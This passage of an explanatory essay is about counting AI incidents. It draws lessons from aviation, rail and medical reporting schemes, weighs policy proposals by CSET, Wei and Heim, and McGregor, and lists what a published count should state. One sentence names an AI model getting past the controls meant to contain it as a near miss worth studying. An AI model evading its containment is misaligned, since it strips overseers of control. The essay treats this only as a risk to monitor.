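The best-known success is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which American pilots and other aviation staff report hazards and mistakes. NASA, which has no power to punish airlines, runs the system and removes names from the reports. With some exceptions, the regulator can't use these reports to penalise anyone. Wei and Heim credit these protections, and early consultation with the industry, for a system that has collected more than two million reports since 1975.

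The number of reports made to a voluntary aviation scheme is good evidence that people trust the scheme, but it is poor evidence of how dangerous flying is. Reports could fall because pilots are making fewer mistakes or because they have become afraid to admit them. A voluntary scheme for AI companies would have the same limitation, so its organisers should not publish its total as a measure of safety.

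Copying the design does not always persuade companies to take part. NASA also runs a confidential scheme for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would join more readily, because these companies compete intensely and have been reluctant to share information about their models. Their staff also have almost no unions, and unions help to run some of the aviation schemes.

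Independent investigators can also help. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot regulate anyone, and it lets outside experts and companies take part. Wei and Heim report that this makes companies more willing to cooperate, because they get access to the findings. For AI incidents, investigators could examine a company's logs and establish whether the system made a difference, which a database editor can't do.

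In medicine, a count of serious harms can leave out most reported incidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Staff have little reason to fear blame when nobody was hurt, and researchers generally agree that people should not be punished for reporting their own near misses.

But fear of consequences can also make people safer. After American states required companies to report data breaches to their attorneys general, complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%. Protection from blame is easiest to defend for near misses and hardest for deaths, where the family may need the same facts to seek compensation.

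With enough sources, a count can become nearly complete. One study estimated that the US aviation regulator's systems receive reports of 91% of collisions between airliners and wildlife. Most reports come through one main channel, but at least ten others add cases or details. A similar system for AI would need to include complaints made to companies. In a European poll, 81% of consumers with a product problem had told the shop or service provider, while 10% had told a government agency.

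Some confidential sharing of AI incidents has begun. The non-profit MITRE opened a scheme in April 2025 for companies to report attacks such as voice cloning and tampering with models, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, distinguished this kind of exchange from formal reports to the government in a presentation to the US standards agency, NIST (2026). The exchange is meant for learning, so it can be continuous and two-way. Formal reports give authorities oversight and have deadlines.

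### Which conclusions follow from a count

One well-documented case is enough to show that a harm can occur, even if its rate is unknown. For example, a company's logs might confirm that its chatbot told someone a fatal dose of a drug was safe. A few cases with the same mechanism show that a fault recurs, and can show that a repair was incomplete, as when Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again after a recall. The number of separate, well-confirmed cases is also a minimum for the total number of harms.

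A low count does not show that the risk of catastrophe is low. Under the 3/n rule used for fatal crashes, five years without a catastrophe would be compatible with a rate of up to 0.6 a year, or a 45% chance of at least one in any given year, though the true risk may be far smaller. The calculation also assumes the risk stays constant. When a company releases a model with new abilities, the years without a catastrophe under older models are little evidence about the new model's risk.

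Everyday incidents may also have different causes from a catastrophe. A company that stops its chatbot from misquoting refund policies has not tested whether the chatbot would help someone make a weapon. Wei and Heim cite research showing that reducing near misses can reduce accidents. That is a good reason to study near misses that could lead to a catastrophe, such as a model getting past the controls meant to contain it, but it does not make a low count of minor errors reassuring.

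A rising count also does not show that systems are getting worse, because use and reporting may have risen too. A presentation by MIT researchers at a NIST workshop described AI incidents as "growing rapidly" and warned on the same slide that most incidents of harm are not reported. Both statements can be true, but if most harms go unreported, a modest improvement in reporting could by itself produce rapid growth in recorded incidents.

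A rising count can still be good evidence of a problem. Suppose reports of a certain harm double while use grows by 20%. For changes in reporting to explain the rest of the rise, the share of harms that people report would have to increase by two thirds (2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.67). Without publicity, a new complaint form or a change in the law, such an increase is unlikely, and the company should look for a fault.

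### Proposals for better counts

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes combining three kinds of reporting. The law would require organisations to report certain incidents. Individuals and groups could report others voluntarily under clear guidelines, and members of the public, journalists and watchdogs could submit their own reports. CSET also recommends a standard way to classify incidents and a board to investigate them. A follow-up paper, *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), sets out what a mandatory report should contain.

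CSET expects this mix of reports to give a more accurate picture of trends. That is plausible only if each kind of report is counted separately. Otherwise, opening a public hotline would make the combined total jump even if the number of mandatory reports hardly changed. Keeping the reports separate would also give analysts the lists from different kinds of sources that they need to estimate how many harms every source missed.

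Wei and Heim describe the conditions under which different reporting systems work, rather than proposing a single system. They suggest that companies report severe incidents quickly and add details later, under thresholds too clear to evade. They favour several channels for people who know different things, as in aviation, where the regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes. They also warn about fragmentation. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. CSET's system could become fragmented too if each agency designed its own form.

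McGregor's advice is more modest because he thinks politics and liability have blocked the larger plans. He recommends that companies collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. He says governments should start with security incidents, for which they already have experience and broad support, and label the data as security incident data. He welcomes H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 that would define terms and create a path to federal reporting.

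This is probably the easiest plan to carry out, and it could make products safer fairly soon, but it would do little to improve public counts. The companies' records would stay private, and a government count of security incidents would leave out most deaths linked to chatbots. If lawyers arranged to keep the records from courts, injured people would also find it harder to prove their cases.

The most valuable step for measuring safety would be to require companies to report a few clearly defined serious harms and how much people use each system. California's rules for testing self-driving cars already require both, but the reporting duties now in force for general-purpose AI do not require companies to publish usage. Regulators would still need voluntary and public reports to learn of unexpected harms.

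### What a published count should state

None of these proposals has to be in place before counters can explain their figures properly. Anyone who publishes a count of AI incidents should state:

1. The definition of an incident, when it last changed, and the total under the old definition if it changed during the period.
2. What adds one to the total, and how the counter finds duplicates.
3. The period covered, the date of the count, and whether each event is listed under the day it happened or the day someone recorded it. The AI Incident Database (2026) does this last part in its round-ups, which give the dates of the incidents.
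4. Where the reports come from, and any new source, search method or reporting rule since the last count.
5. Separate totals for confirmed and suspected cases, and for harms and near misses.
6. Whether the AI system had to cause the harm, contribute to it or merely be present.
7. The exposure, who measured it, and which versions of the system it covers.
8. The range that chance alone could produce, and an estimate of how many cases the count has missed.
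9. Who did the counting, who paid for it, and whether they benefit from a high or low number.
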